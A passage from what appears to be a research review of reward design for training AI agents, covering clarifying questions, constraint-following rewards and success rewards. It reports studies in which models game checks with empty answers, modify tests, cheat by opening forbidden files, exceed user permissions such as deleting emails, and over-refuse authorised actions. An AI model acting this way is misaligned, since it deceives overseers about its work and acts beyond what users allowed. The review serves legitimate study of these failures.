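*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require knowing the user's goal. It measures how much the user's reply changes the probability of the agent's next action, compared with the same conversation with the reply blanked out. This shows whether the agent used the reply, but not whether the reply led it in the right direction. The method therefore adds a reward for the final result, and gives the information score more weight when all the rollouts in a group have similar outcomes. The extra weight helps when every attempt fails, but in those groups the final result can't correct a misleading information score. The method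 beat GRPO-based training by 14% to 16%.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, September 2026) separates the decision to ask from the quality of the question. Its method, CIGAsk, measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, assigns to the correct answer. When the model in training did the scoring instead, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87.3% when the frozen copy did the scoring.

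CIGAsk also adds a bonus or penalty based on whether human annotators labelled the query as ambiguous. Asking at least once earns 0.3 if the query is ambiguous and loses 0.3 if it is clear. Not asking loses 0.3 on an ambiguous query and earns 0 on a clear one. If the model thinks a query has probability a of being ambiguous, the expected bonus is 0.3(2a − 1) for asking and −0.3a for not asking. Asking is therefore better whenever a is above one third, so this part of the reward favours asking about many queries that are probably clear.

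The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables. All four versions also received a reward for the accuracy of the final answer.

| Added reward | Answer score (F1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

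Rewarding information gain alone did little to make the model ask questions, because it can only reinforce questions that already appear in the rollouts. The ambiguity bonus made asking common and also raised the rate of needless questions. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the last row, the query would already be clear in roughly 61% of the conversations where the model asks a question. The answer score was still the highest of the four, but it doesn't account for the user's time.

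Over-asking also depended on the starting model. Gemma-2-9B, trained with the same method, asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. When Li and colleagues raised the bonus and its matching penalties to 0.5 in the original model, it asked less often about both kinds of query. The larger bonus may have failed to increase over-asking partly because the break-even probability is one third at any bonus size, but each setting had only one training run.

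Software problems often lack several details at once, and the user may not know all of them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI to ask a set of questions before a coding agent starts work. They first removed different kinds of information from real problem reports and measured the effect on the agent. Error messages had the strongest association with success. The reward then averages four scores:

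- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the request doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share of questions that aren't generic or repetitive.
- **Answerability:** the share of questions that the original, complete report can answer.
- **Task relevance:** how strongly the kind of information requested is associated with success.

A set of questions that fails an early check gets no reward for the later checks. All four scores are shares or averages, so adding a poor question lowers the total.

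On 250 software problems, the reward made CLARITI ask more questions, and the extra questions helped. Before reinforcement learning, CLARITI asked 1.5 questions on average, and the coding agent's success rate was 24.2%. Afterward, it asked 3.0 and the success rate was 36.8%. With questions from GPT-5, a larger model, the agent solved three fewer problems (35.6%), although GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions on average. The agent solved 22.4% without questions and 41.6% with the complete report.

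Even so, the complete report contained answers to only about 37% of CLARITI's questions. When the researchers removed the answerability score, success fell to 24.4%, which they attribute to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. But the share of answerable questions fell by only three percentage points, which seems too little to explain such a large drop in success.

A simpler reward can also improve questions if the developer knows what information is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports an experiment that added 0.3 to the reward for each question about a real obstacle and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under this rule alone, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a one-in-four chance of finding an obstacle, so the model could gain reward by guessing often. But training increased both the share of obstacles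 that the model asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant.

### Question budgets and models that stop asking

With a question budget, a model can ask a fixed number of questions before it is penalised for asking more. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested budgets with a simulated household robot in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*. A user might ask for "the cup" in a home with several cups, and the robot has to find them, ask yes-or-no questions and deliver the right one. The robot earns reward for finishing the task, for completing intermediate parts of it and for asking questions that narrow the choice. It loses a little reward for every step it takes and more for each question over the budget.

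The researchers trained separate robot agents with budgets of K, K + 1, K + 2 and K + 4 questions, where K is the minimum number a task requires. Agents with larger budgets succeeded more often but asked more questions relative to the minimum. They used the extra questions even though only relevant ones earned a reward. Developers can therefore use the budget to choose between fewer interruptions and more successes. But when Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions in their customer-service system, success first improved, then levelled off or declined.

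The household experiment also shows what can happen when the reward leaves out questions. The table gives results in homes the robot hadn't seen during training, with a budget of K for the full reward.

| Reward | Success | Questions relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Intermediate steps | 34.9% | 3.8 |
| Full reward, including useful questions | 89.8% | 2.6 |

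When rewarded for success alone, the robot asked no questions and never completed a task. With the full reward, it succeeded nine times out of ten but asked 2.6 times the minimum number of questions, despite the penalty for going over budget. That figure somewhat overstates the over-asking, because the minimum is based on an ideal choice of questions.

Sun and colleagues' agent asked too much when questions carried no penalty, whereas this robot stopped asking. The difference is probably due to how often each model could succeed. The coding agent started with 36 billion parameters, already asked some questions and often found some of the right functions, so asking the user for help could quickly improve its score. The robot's model had only 0.5 billion parameters and had to explore, ask, fetch and deliver before it received any reward. Its questions almost never led to success, but every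 step, including each question, brought a small penalty. Li and colleagues' model fell between these two. It had learned to answer but never asked questions before reinforcement learning, and a reward for accuracy alone led it to ask about only 8.7% of ambiguous queries.

### Simulated users who answer everything

All the rewards above depend on someone answering the model's questions, and in training that is usually a program or another language model. It doesn't get tired or annoyed, so asking doesn't lower the reward unless the developer adds a penalty. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of research in which language models playing users are poor substitutes for people because their replies are too predictable and cooperative. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents succeeded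 in 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people and in as many as 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated users gave all the relevant information at the start and patiently worked around the agent's mistakes.

A simulator that reveals too much can also undermine a reward for information. If it reveals the whole goal in reply to "Can you tell me more?", that generic question earns as much reward as a targeted one. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulator that gives details only in response to specific, relevant questions. Li and colleagues' simulator responds to vague questions by asking the model to be more specific.

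An unreliable user simulator causes the opposite problem, too few questions. When Li and colleagues simulated the user with a 3-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-4o, the trained assistant asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous queries, down from 87.3%. The smaller model's reply matched the user's real intention in only one of the eight conversations checked. The assistant learned to ask less often because asking had become less useful.

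Sun and colleagues tested their agent with 33 people who had programming experience. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other models. Participants thought the number of questions was about right 79% of the time and gave the agent an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. But some complained about generic, repeated or excessive questions, and the agent going in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. The agent also asked more questions that required extra work than the other models did, although such questions had been rare in training. The researchers think this is partly because the simulator's estimates of effort didn't match the effort real people experienced.

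## Can a model meet every stated constraint and still not do the task?

A short program can check a word limit or a required format without a simulated user, so these constraints are easier to score than a clarifying question. Developers therefore train models on large numbers of them. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, developers generated 14,000 prompts with checkable constraints. One sample constraint requires exactly three paragraphs of under 40 words each, with the word "therefore" appearing once. A larger model wrote a Python function to check each constraint.

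If the reward comes only from these programs, it has an intent term and no success term. The DeepSeek V4 Pro response described earlier shows how little a model has to write to earn that reward. The prompt combined a request with a rule to include exactly five numbers. The model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed because the program only counted numbers and didn't check whether the response fulfilled the request.

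An answer with little content is often more likely to meet a constraint than one that does the task. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of breaking a rule against repeating words. A one-sentence answer passes 95% of the time, while a 20-sentence answer passes only 36% of the time. If the reward depends only on meeting the constraint, training favours the short answer, or padding if the constraint is a minimum length.

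### Trading the request for the constraint

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how a family of open models was trained, briefly mentions over-optimised outputs in some constraint-training runs where the model had moved far from its starting point. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues gave the first clear account of the problem in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). They introduced IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts that combine real user requests with 58 kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. An older benchmark, IFEval, has only 25 kinds, and many models already scored above 80% on it.

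The researchers added constraints to ordinary instructions and trained a model on them using GRPO, with a reward for each constraint met. GPT-4.1 then rated how well the responses answered the requests, with the constraints removed from the prompts. The trained model met more constraints than the starting model, but its answers got lower ratings on both benchmarks.

In one extreme case, the user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer also had to be at least 972 words long, highlight six sections and include several unrelated words, such as "shoulder" and "interview". The model repeated the required words in bold over and over and never mentioned the price. A long solution could easily have included those words, so the constraints didn't prevent a correct answer.

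To restore the missing success term, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people or other judges would prefer. If V is the score for constraints and S is the reward model's rating, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is 0 or lower

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average rating. Suppose a prompt has one constraint worth 1 point. A good answer that meets it earns 2, an empty answer that meets it earns 0.5, and any answer that breaks it earns 0. This scoring strongly favors a good answer over an empty one when both meet the constraint, but an empty answer that meets it still earns more than a good answer that breaks it.

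The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's on ordinary requests.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint reward and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model prevented most of the loss on ordinary requests, but only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench remained. Shorter training may partly explain the smaller gain, because the combined run lasted 1,100 steps, while the researchers' runs typically lasted about 2,000.

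*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the development of a Russian-language assistant for the company T-Tech. Errors in following instructions and formats had made up 37.9% of the failures in the company's traffic, so the researchers trained a model on checkable constraints. Its average reward rose while its answers became much shorter.

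In one example, the system's instructions required an acrostic, a text in which the first letters of the lines spell a word, in this case "EXAMPLE" in the English translation. The user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans has them. The model wrote only the seven letters, each on its own line, and did not give the answer, 50.

The researchers adopted Pyatkin and colleagues' rule but replaced the fixed threshold of 7 with a different one for each prompt. A larger model answered each prompt eight times, and the average rating of those answers became that prompt's threshold. This avoids setting the same standard for an easy prompt and a very difficult one.

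In an 8-billion-parameter model, the new reward raised accuracy on individual constraints in a Russian version of IFEval from 76.5% to 80.2%, while a penalty based on length reached 79.4%. But this benchmark measures only whether answers meet constraints, so it can't show whether they became useful again. The 32-billion-parameter model trained for constraints with the final reward provides better evidence. Its score rose from 92.45 to 94.88 on a public test of general answers and fell from 66.00 to 64.34 on the company's own test, so its answers hadn't collapsed.

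A yes-or-no check can replace the rating. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to judge whether the response does what the user actually wanted, and gives the reward only if the response passes both this check and the constraint checks. To measure exploitation, the researchers wrote trap prompts. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in brackets as an example. A model that copies the example passes the format check without writing a title.

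When only programs checked the responses, the model exploited as many as 65.74% of the trap prompts during training. In the main comparison, the intent check reduced the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A model trained without the check scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high rate of exploitation, so the benchmark score didn't reveal the problem. A KL penalty didn't prevent the exploitation.

### How common the problem is

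In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues looked for the same pattern in already released models. They gave leading models IFBench requests with and without the constraints, and three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well the responses answered the requests. All the models answered well without constraints. When constraints were added, the models that satisfied the most of them tended to give worse answers, and their ratings fell furthest.

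Public rankings can hide this decline. For example, Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores. The pattern across models doesn't show that constraint training caused the decline, because the models differ in many other ways.

OLMo 3, a family of open models, allows a closer comparison because its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier versions had learned from comparisons of better and worse answers. In all three before-and-after pairs, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. Both versions in a pair share the same earlier training, but the reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so training on constraints may not be the only cause of the worse answers.

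Yoon and colleagues also trained their own models on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. The reward was the share of constraints met. The five configurations mentioned earlier were Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They learned to meet more constraints while their answers got worse.

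Quality fell in every configuration. It fell most with constraints on individual words, which were the hardest for the starting models. Training improved compliance most on those constraints and also made the answers much shorter, as expected from the arithmetic about short answers.

### Rewarding answers that fit the request

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule, a formula for combining probabilities, to identify what the constraint reward leaves out. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. The most probable response to the full prompt is the one that maximises

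log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first part measures whether the response meets the constraints, which a program can check. The second measures how probable the response would be as an answer to the request alone. A constraint reward omits the second, so training can raise the first while lowering the second.

The average log-probability that the starting model assigns to a response's tokens gives an estimate of the second part. In one example, a user asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The starting model's answer averaged −1.25, or a typical probability of 0.29 per token. The constraint-trained model wrote two sentences, one of which only stated that every sentence ends with an emoji. Its answer averaged −5.05, or a typical probability of about 0.006, and was rated 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 5 for the starting model's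 answer.

If the remedy is a bonus for high likelihood, the model can get the bonus by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. When the researchers tried this with the smaller Qwen3 model, the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71.3% to 17.7%.

Their method, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), instead rewards likelihood within a range:

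1. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them.
2. The starting model then calculates how likely each answer is, given only the request. The likelihood of the constrained answer becomes the lower limit, and that of the unconstrained answer becomes the upper limit.
3. During training, each rollout receives a score for the share of constraints it meets. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates the rollout's likelihood in the same way as before.
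4. A rollout below the lower limit keeps its constraint score but gets no bonus, because it may answer the request less well than the starting model did.
5. A rollout between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint.
6. A rollout above the upper limit gets 0, even if it meets every constraint, because such a high likelihood may come from repetition.

If the constrained answer is the more likely of the two, the range is empty and no rollout can earn the bonus. Rollouts above the upper limit still get 0.

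A small bonus can affect training as much as a large one because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose an empty answer that meets every constraint earns 1.0 and a good answer earns 1.1. If all eight rollouts meet the constraints and half of them earn the bonus, those four get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1, just as they would with a much larger bonus. This probably helps explain why every bonus the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 1.0, preserved quality.

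The table compares the rewards on the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
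| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Removing the lower limit brought back the very short answers, and removing the upper limit made answers longer and worse. A strong KL penalty was a poor substitute for CALIF. With the penalty strong enough to keep quality at 3.98 under the constraint reward, constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.00.

Across the five configurations, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, while quality rose slightly from 4.51 to 4.59. The constraint gain was less than half that of the constraint-only reward. On three benchmarks that score answers against written criteria, including usefulness, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for the constraint-only reward.

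The researchers also tried rewarding a judge's rating instead of likelihood. This usually produced better answers that met fewer constraints. Tülu 3 trained with a stronger judge scored 5.43 on quality and 26.89 on constraints, compared with 5.23 and 29.78 with CALIF. Training with the judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same rating instructions as the final test. CALIF is cheaper because it needs no judge, but it relies on a starting model that already answers the requests well.

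### Is lower quality a fair price for a hard constraint?

Some constraints unavoidably make an answer worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best such summary would probably be worse than an ordinary one, but a user who asked for it might still be satisfied. Both research teams had judges rate how well responses answered the request alone, so a lower rating can reflect a real loss of quality caused by the constraint.

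Comparing results with and without a constraint therefore can't settle the question by itself. Pyatkin and colleagues removed prompts from IFBench if a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint, but the remaining constraints can still make an answer worse. Even so, the constraint probably doesn't account for DeepSeek's drop from 9.33 to 2.00, because a full explanation can contain exactly five numbers.

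A better test is to look at prompts where the starting model already met the constraints. Yoon and colleagues measured how quality changed on these prompts and on those where the model met the constraints only after training.

| Training reward | Met before and after training | Met only after training |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints only | −1.26 | −2.05 |
| CALIF | +0.01 | −0.28 |

Meeting the constraints can't have required the drop of 1.26, because the starting model had already met them with better answers. In one case, a user asked what a piece of Python code does and required that no word appear more than five times. The starting model gave a short explanation within the limit and scored 7 out of 10. The constraint-trained model answered with the single word "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

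The drop of 2.05 is harder to judge, since the starting model hadn't met those constraints. CALIF's much smaller drop suggests that most of the loss was avoidable. For example, a user asked for a list defining four musical forms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The starting model gave the definitions without the markers, the constraint-trained model gave the markers with only the names of the forms, and the CALIF model gave both markers and definitions. But CALIF met fewer constraints overall, and the ones it missed may be those that reduce quality most, so part of the 2.05 drop could be a reasonable tradeoff for meeting more constraints.

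Models can also do worse when a constraint should not make the task harder. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had solved and turned features of its correct answers, such as their length or certain words, into constraints. They then gave the model each problem again with five of these constraints. Averaged over mathematics, questions that require several facts, and programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of the problems again, while many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved only 65% to 82%.

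Some of that loss is chance, because a model that solves a problem once may fail on the next try. As a control, the researchers reworded mathematics problems to be as long as the constrained ones, but added no constraints. Six models solved 92.6% to 97.9% of these, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% of the problems with constraints. The constraints themselves therefore seem to have lowered each model's mathematics score by about 3 to 8 percentage points.

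The constraints don't justify that loss either, since the model had already written a correct answer that met them. But Qi and colleagues tested ordinary released models that had been trained in many ways, so a reward for constraints isn't necessarily the cause. The same interference may explain part of the decline that Yoon and colleagues found in leading models. It can't explain the decline in their own training runs, because those models faced the same constraints before and after training.

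## When does the model pursue success and give up the user's intent?

A model can finish a task by ignoring an instruction, breaking a specification or using access the user never gave it. Training is likely to produce this failure when the success reward is easier to earn than the intent reward. Rewarding a model only for following constraints can produce the opposite failure, in which it neglects the task.

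### What makes success the cheap term

The success reward is easy to collect when the model can already complete the task some of the time, by any route, and an exact check scores every attempt. Mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests fit this description. If half the rollouts succeed, the model learns something about success from almost every update.

The intent term may rarely affect training. Suppose an agent oversteps its permissions in 2% of rollouts. The term then varies within only 15% of groups of eight rollouts, or 8% if the judge notices half of the violations.

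A poor judge can also make overstepping profitable. Suppose success is worth 1 point and a shortcut raises the chance of success by Δ. The judge flags a violation with probability d, wrongly flags a permitted rollout with probability f, and subtracts c points for each flag. The shortcut raises the expected reward when

Δ > c(d − f)

For example, suppose success earns 1 point, each flag subtracts 1 point, and a shortcut raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. If the judge flags 40% of violations and raises no false alarms, the shortcut gains an average of 0.3 points from success but loses 0.4 to flags, so honest work scores higher. If the judge also flags 15% of permitted rollouts, the shortcut loses only 0.25 points more to flags than honest work does, so the shortcut scores higher. Even without false alarms, the shortcut would nearly match honest work, averaging 0.48 points to its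 0.50, if the judge subtracted points only when the task succeeded.

A judge that reads only the final answer may do no better than chance. If an agent opens a private file on the way to a correct answer, that answer may look the same as an honest one. Then d and f are equal, and any gain in success makes the shortcut worthwhile. The gain is largest when the permitted route is hard.

A model can learn success first even when the reward has another accurate term, as the tool-calling models did when they learned correctness before format. If success is the only term, nothing in the reward protects the user's wishes. For example, models trained with right-or-wrong grading on factual questions stopped answering "I don't know" entirely.

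### Reasoning training and ignored instructions

Much of the evidence about ignored instructions comes from training on success alone. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, 420 mathematics problems from primary-school to competition level. Each has one to three constraints that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on only 50.71% of the problems.

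Those models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained four of their own with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and had no intent term.

| Model | Constraints met, before | Constraints met, after | Mathematics score, before | Mathematics score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% | 9.52% | 1.21 | 14.58 |
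| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% | 10.48% | 13.59 | 28.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% | 8.33% | 18.91 | 24.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% | 7.85% | 20.68 | 32.61 |

All four models met fewer constraints after training, but three of the drops were only two, four and eight problems out of 420. Qwen2.5-7B's drop of 23 problems is harder to attribute to chance. In another run, a bonus of 0.1 for marking where the reasoning starts and ends brought that model's constraint score back to 14.52%, although the bonus had nothing to do with the user's constraints. Its mathematics score in that run was 24.80. The bonus did not help the two Math models.

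Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of problems on which it met all the constraints rose from 17.14% to 19.05%, while its mathematics score fell from 36.13 to 28.73. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the share fell to 14.29% and the score rose to 39.82. Both runs rewarded only correctness, so the reward can't explain the difference between them.

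Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning, with no further training, raised Qwen3-32B's rate of following them from 43.81% to 59.29%, but its rate of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. Some of the failures to follow constraints therefore look more like forgetting than a learned preference for success. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts.

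Later results are mixed. According to the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 forgot slightly more instructions than their non-reasoning counterparts, but this didn't necessarily hold for other model families. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and another on constraints. They then tested both on MathIF, checking whether each response was correct, met the constraints, or did both.

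| Training reward | Correct | Constraints met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| Correct answers only | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| Constraints only | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |

Training on correct answers left obedience almost unchanged. The share of responses that were both correct and obedient, 11.8%, is also about what we would expect if the two were unrelated, since 47.2% of 25.3% is 11.9%. Two low rates produce a small overlap even without a trade-off, so a small overlap alone doesn't show that there is one. Fu and colleagues had also found few responses that were both correct and obedient, but took this as a sign that models often sacrifice one for the other.

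Training on success may still make obedience harder to learn later. On IFEval, the mathematics reward raised the average rate of meeting constraints by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which the model met them at least once in 32 tries fell by 9.8 points. On more prompts, the model now either always obeyed or never did, and GRPO can't learn from such prompts. When Wei, Su and colleagues then trained the mathematics model on constraints, it met more of them but lost much of its skill at mathematics. A KL penalty strong enough to preserve most of that skill also gave the smallest gains on constraints. The team ran each configuration only once.

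These experiments show that training on success doesn't reliably improve instruction following and sometimes reduces it. No run rewarded both success and instruction following, so the experiments don't show a composite reward failing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends that developers include a term for instructions or format in the reward, or at least test instruction following separately.

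### Passing tests against the specification

In coding, the user's intent is often a written specification, and the success check is a set of tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made the two conflict by changing the tests for existing coding tasks so that no program could pass them and still follow the specification. Agents were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent that passed must therefore have violated the specification or changed the tests.

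GPT-5 passed 76% of realistic software tasks when one test expected a wrong value, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of shorter programming puzzles when one test expected a wrong value.

Stricter instructions reduced cheating, especially on puzzles with contradictory tests, where GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% under the strictest. On the software problems, the same kind of change lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a human reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and the rate of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 could evidently often recognise the conflict, and it usually stopped when it had an approved way to do so.

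Frequent feedback about success made cheating somewhat more common. When agents could submit several times and see which tests failed, the average cheating rate on contradictory software tasks rose from 33% to 38%. The pass rate on the original tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%.

The released models that Zhong and colleagues tested sometimes put success before a stated specification, but their full training rewards aren't public, so the results don't show whether training had penalised this. The tasks also left no way to satisfy both the intent and success terms. Phan, Yang and colleagues point out in *CheatBench* (2026) that inconsistent tests can lead an agent to repair an apparent mistake and openly report the repair, which is not clearly cheating.

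They designed their own benchmark with tasks that appear possible to complete honestly. It covers ten kinds of work, from mathematical research to board games. In most of them, the agent can find a clue leading to material it shouldn't use, such as another candidate's answer. The prompts make clear from context that the agent is expected to work honestly, usually without an explicit ban.

In September 2026, overall cheating rates for nine current agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On software repair, where cheating meant looking for the existing fix, GPT-6 Sol cheated on none of the tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated on 68%. But GPT-6 Sol's overall rate was 72%, so its good behaviour in software repair didn't carry over to other work. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

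Older models, including GPT-5, cheated less on matched tasks. They found fewer opportunities to cheat and took fewer of those they found. The software around the model matters too. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's agent software with a general-purpose program, the average rate for Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

Cheating on this scale also makes it hard to measure what models can do. The Decoder reported that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

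The training rewards behind these agents are also mostly unknown, but Phan and colleagues mention one training run whose reward included a term for honesty. Anthropic rolled the run back after agents learned, among other things, to game that term with excessive disclaimers, which were an easy way to collect the reward for intent.

### Exceeding the user's permissions

An agent can also complete the right task and do something else the user never authorised. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks which emails to delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. An agent could complete every task within its permissions, but nothing stopped it from exceeding them.

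The researchers tested four models with three kinds of agent software and two levels of reasoning effort, in 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). On matched tasks, ordinary pressures in the task led agents to overstep more often than malicious instructions did (23.5% versus 17.6%).

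The researchers' counts imply that agents completed about 92% of tasks both in runs where they overstepped their permissions and in runs where they didn't. In most of the runs where they overstepped, then, agents don't seem to have done so for the sake of success. But training that rewards only success has no direct way to discourage overstepping that leaves the success score unchanged.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of task. Consulting the user may reduce overstepping, or agents may ask more often in situations where they were already likely to be careful.

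Whether the user states the limits also matters. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran harmless requests with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. In the paired scenarios, the coding agent Claude Code never overstepped when given the statement, but its rate of overstepping was 17.1% without it. An intent term that covers only explicit limits could therefore miss much of the problem, since the agent in this comparison overstepped only when it had to infer the limits.

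Qu and colleagues also found that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent software. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asked before continuing. In Zhang's experiment, rates differed little between kinds of software, perhaps because the test environment deliberately left forbidden actions possible. *SNARE* (2026) reports overstepping in 19.51% of 10,000 harmless coding runs. Its method favoured scenarios that had already triggered the behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

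Some models are too cautious instead. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes another benchmark, AgentBoundary, on which models reliably blocked unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that looked risky.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI changed the grading used in reinforcement learning, but it also changed other parts of training, including the pretraining data. So the comparison can't show how much an intent reward contributed, or whether the new grading included one.

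Training experiments by Shen and by Tu and Tu give clearer evidence about rewards. When Shen rewarded only success, profitable violations of a usage limit increased. Tu and Tu also penalised unnecessary authority, and the agents completed more tasks within their permissions. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that an accurate intent term can prevent this failure.

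### When the success check pays for doing nothing

A success reward can also be easy to collect because its check passes an agent that does nothing. τ-bench tests agents on handling customer requests under a company's rules. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit, reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6.0% on its retail tasks.

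τ-bench checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's reply contains certain text. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse the refund, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that stops immediately also leaves it unchanged, so it passes.

The audit tested a benchmark and did not train a model, but the same check could cause problems as part of a composite reward. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so on the airline tasks it might earn the full 1 point for intent and average 0.38 for success, a total of 1.38. An agent that completes half the tasks and respects the user's wishes 80% of the time would average only 1.30. Training could then favour inaction, even though the developer had included the success term to prevent it.

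### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would use requests that contain both a task and a limit set by the user. Each would have a permitted solution that the starting model sometimes finds. The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Train copies of the same model on success alone, on intent alone and on both, with several runs of each.
2. In the runs that reward both, vary one condition at a time: how often the judge misses violations, how often the limit matters, and whether the judge sees the whole episode or only the final output.
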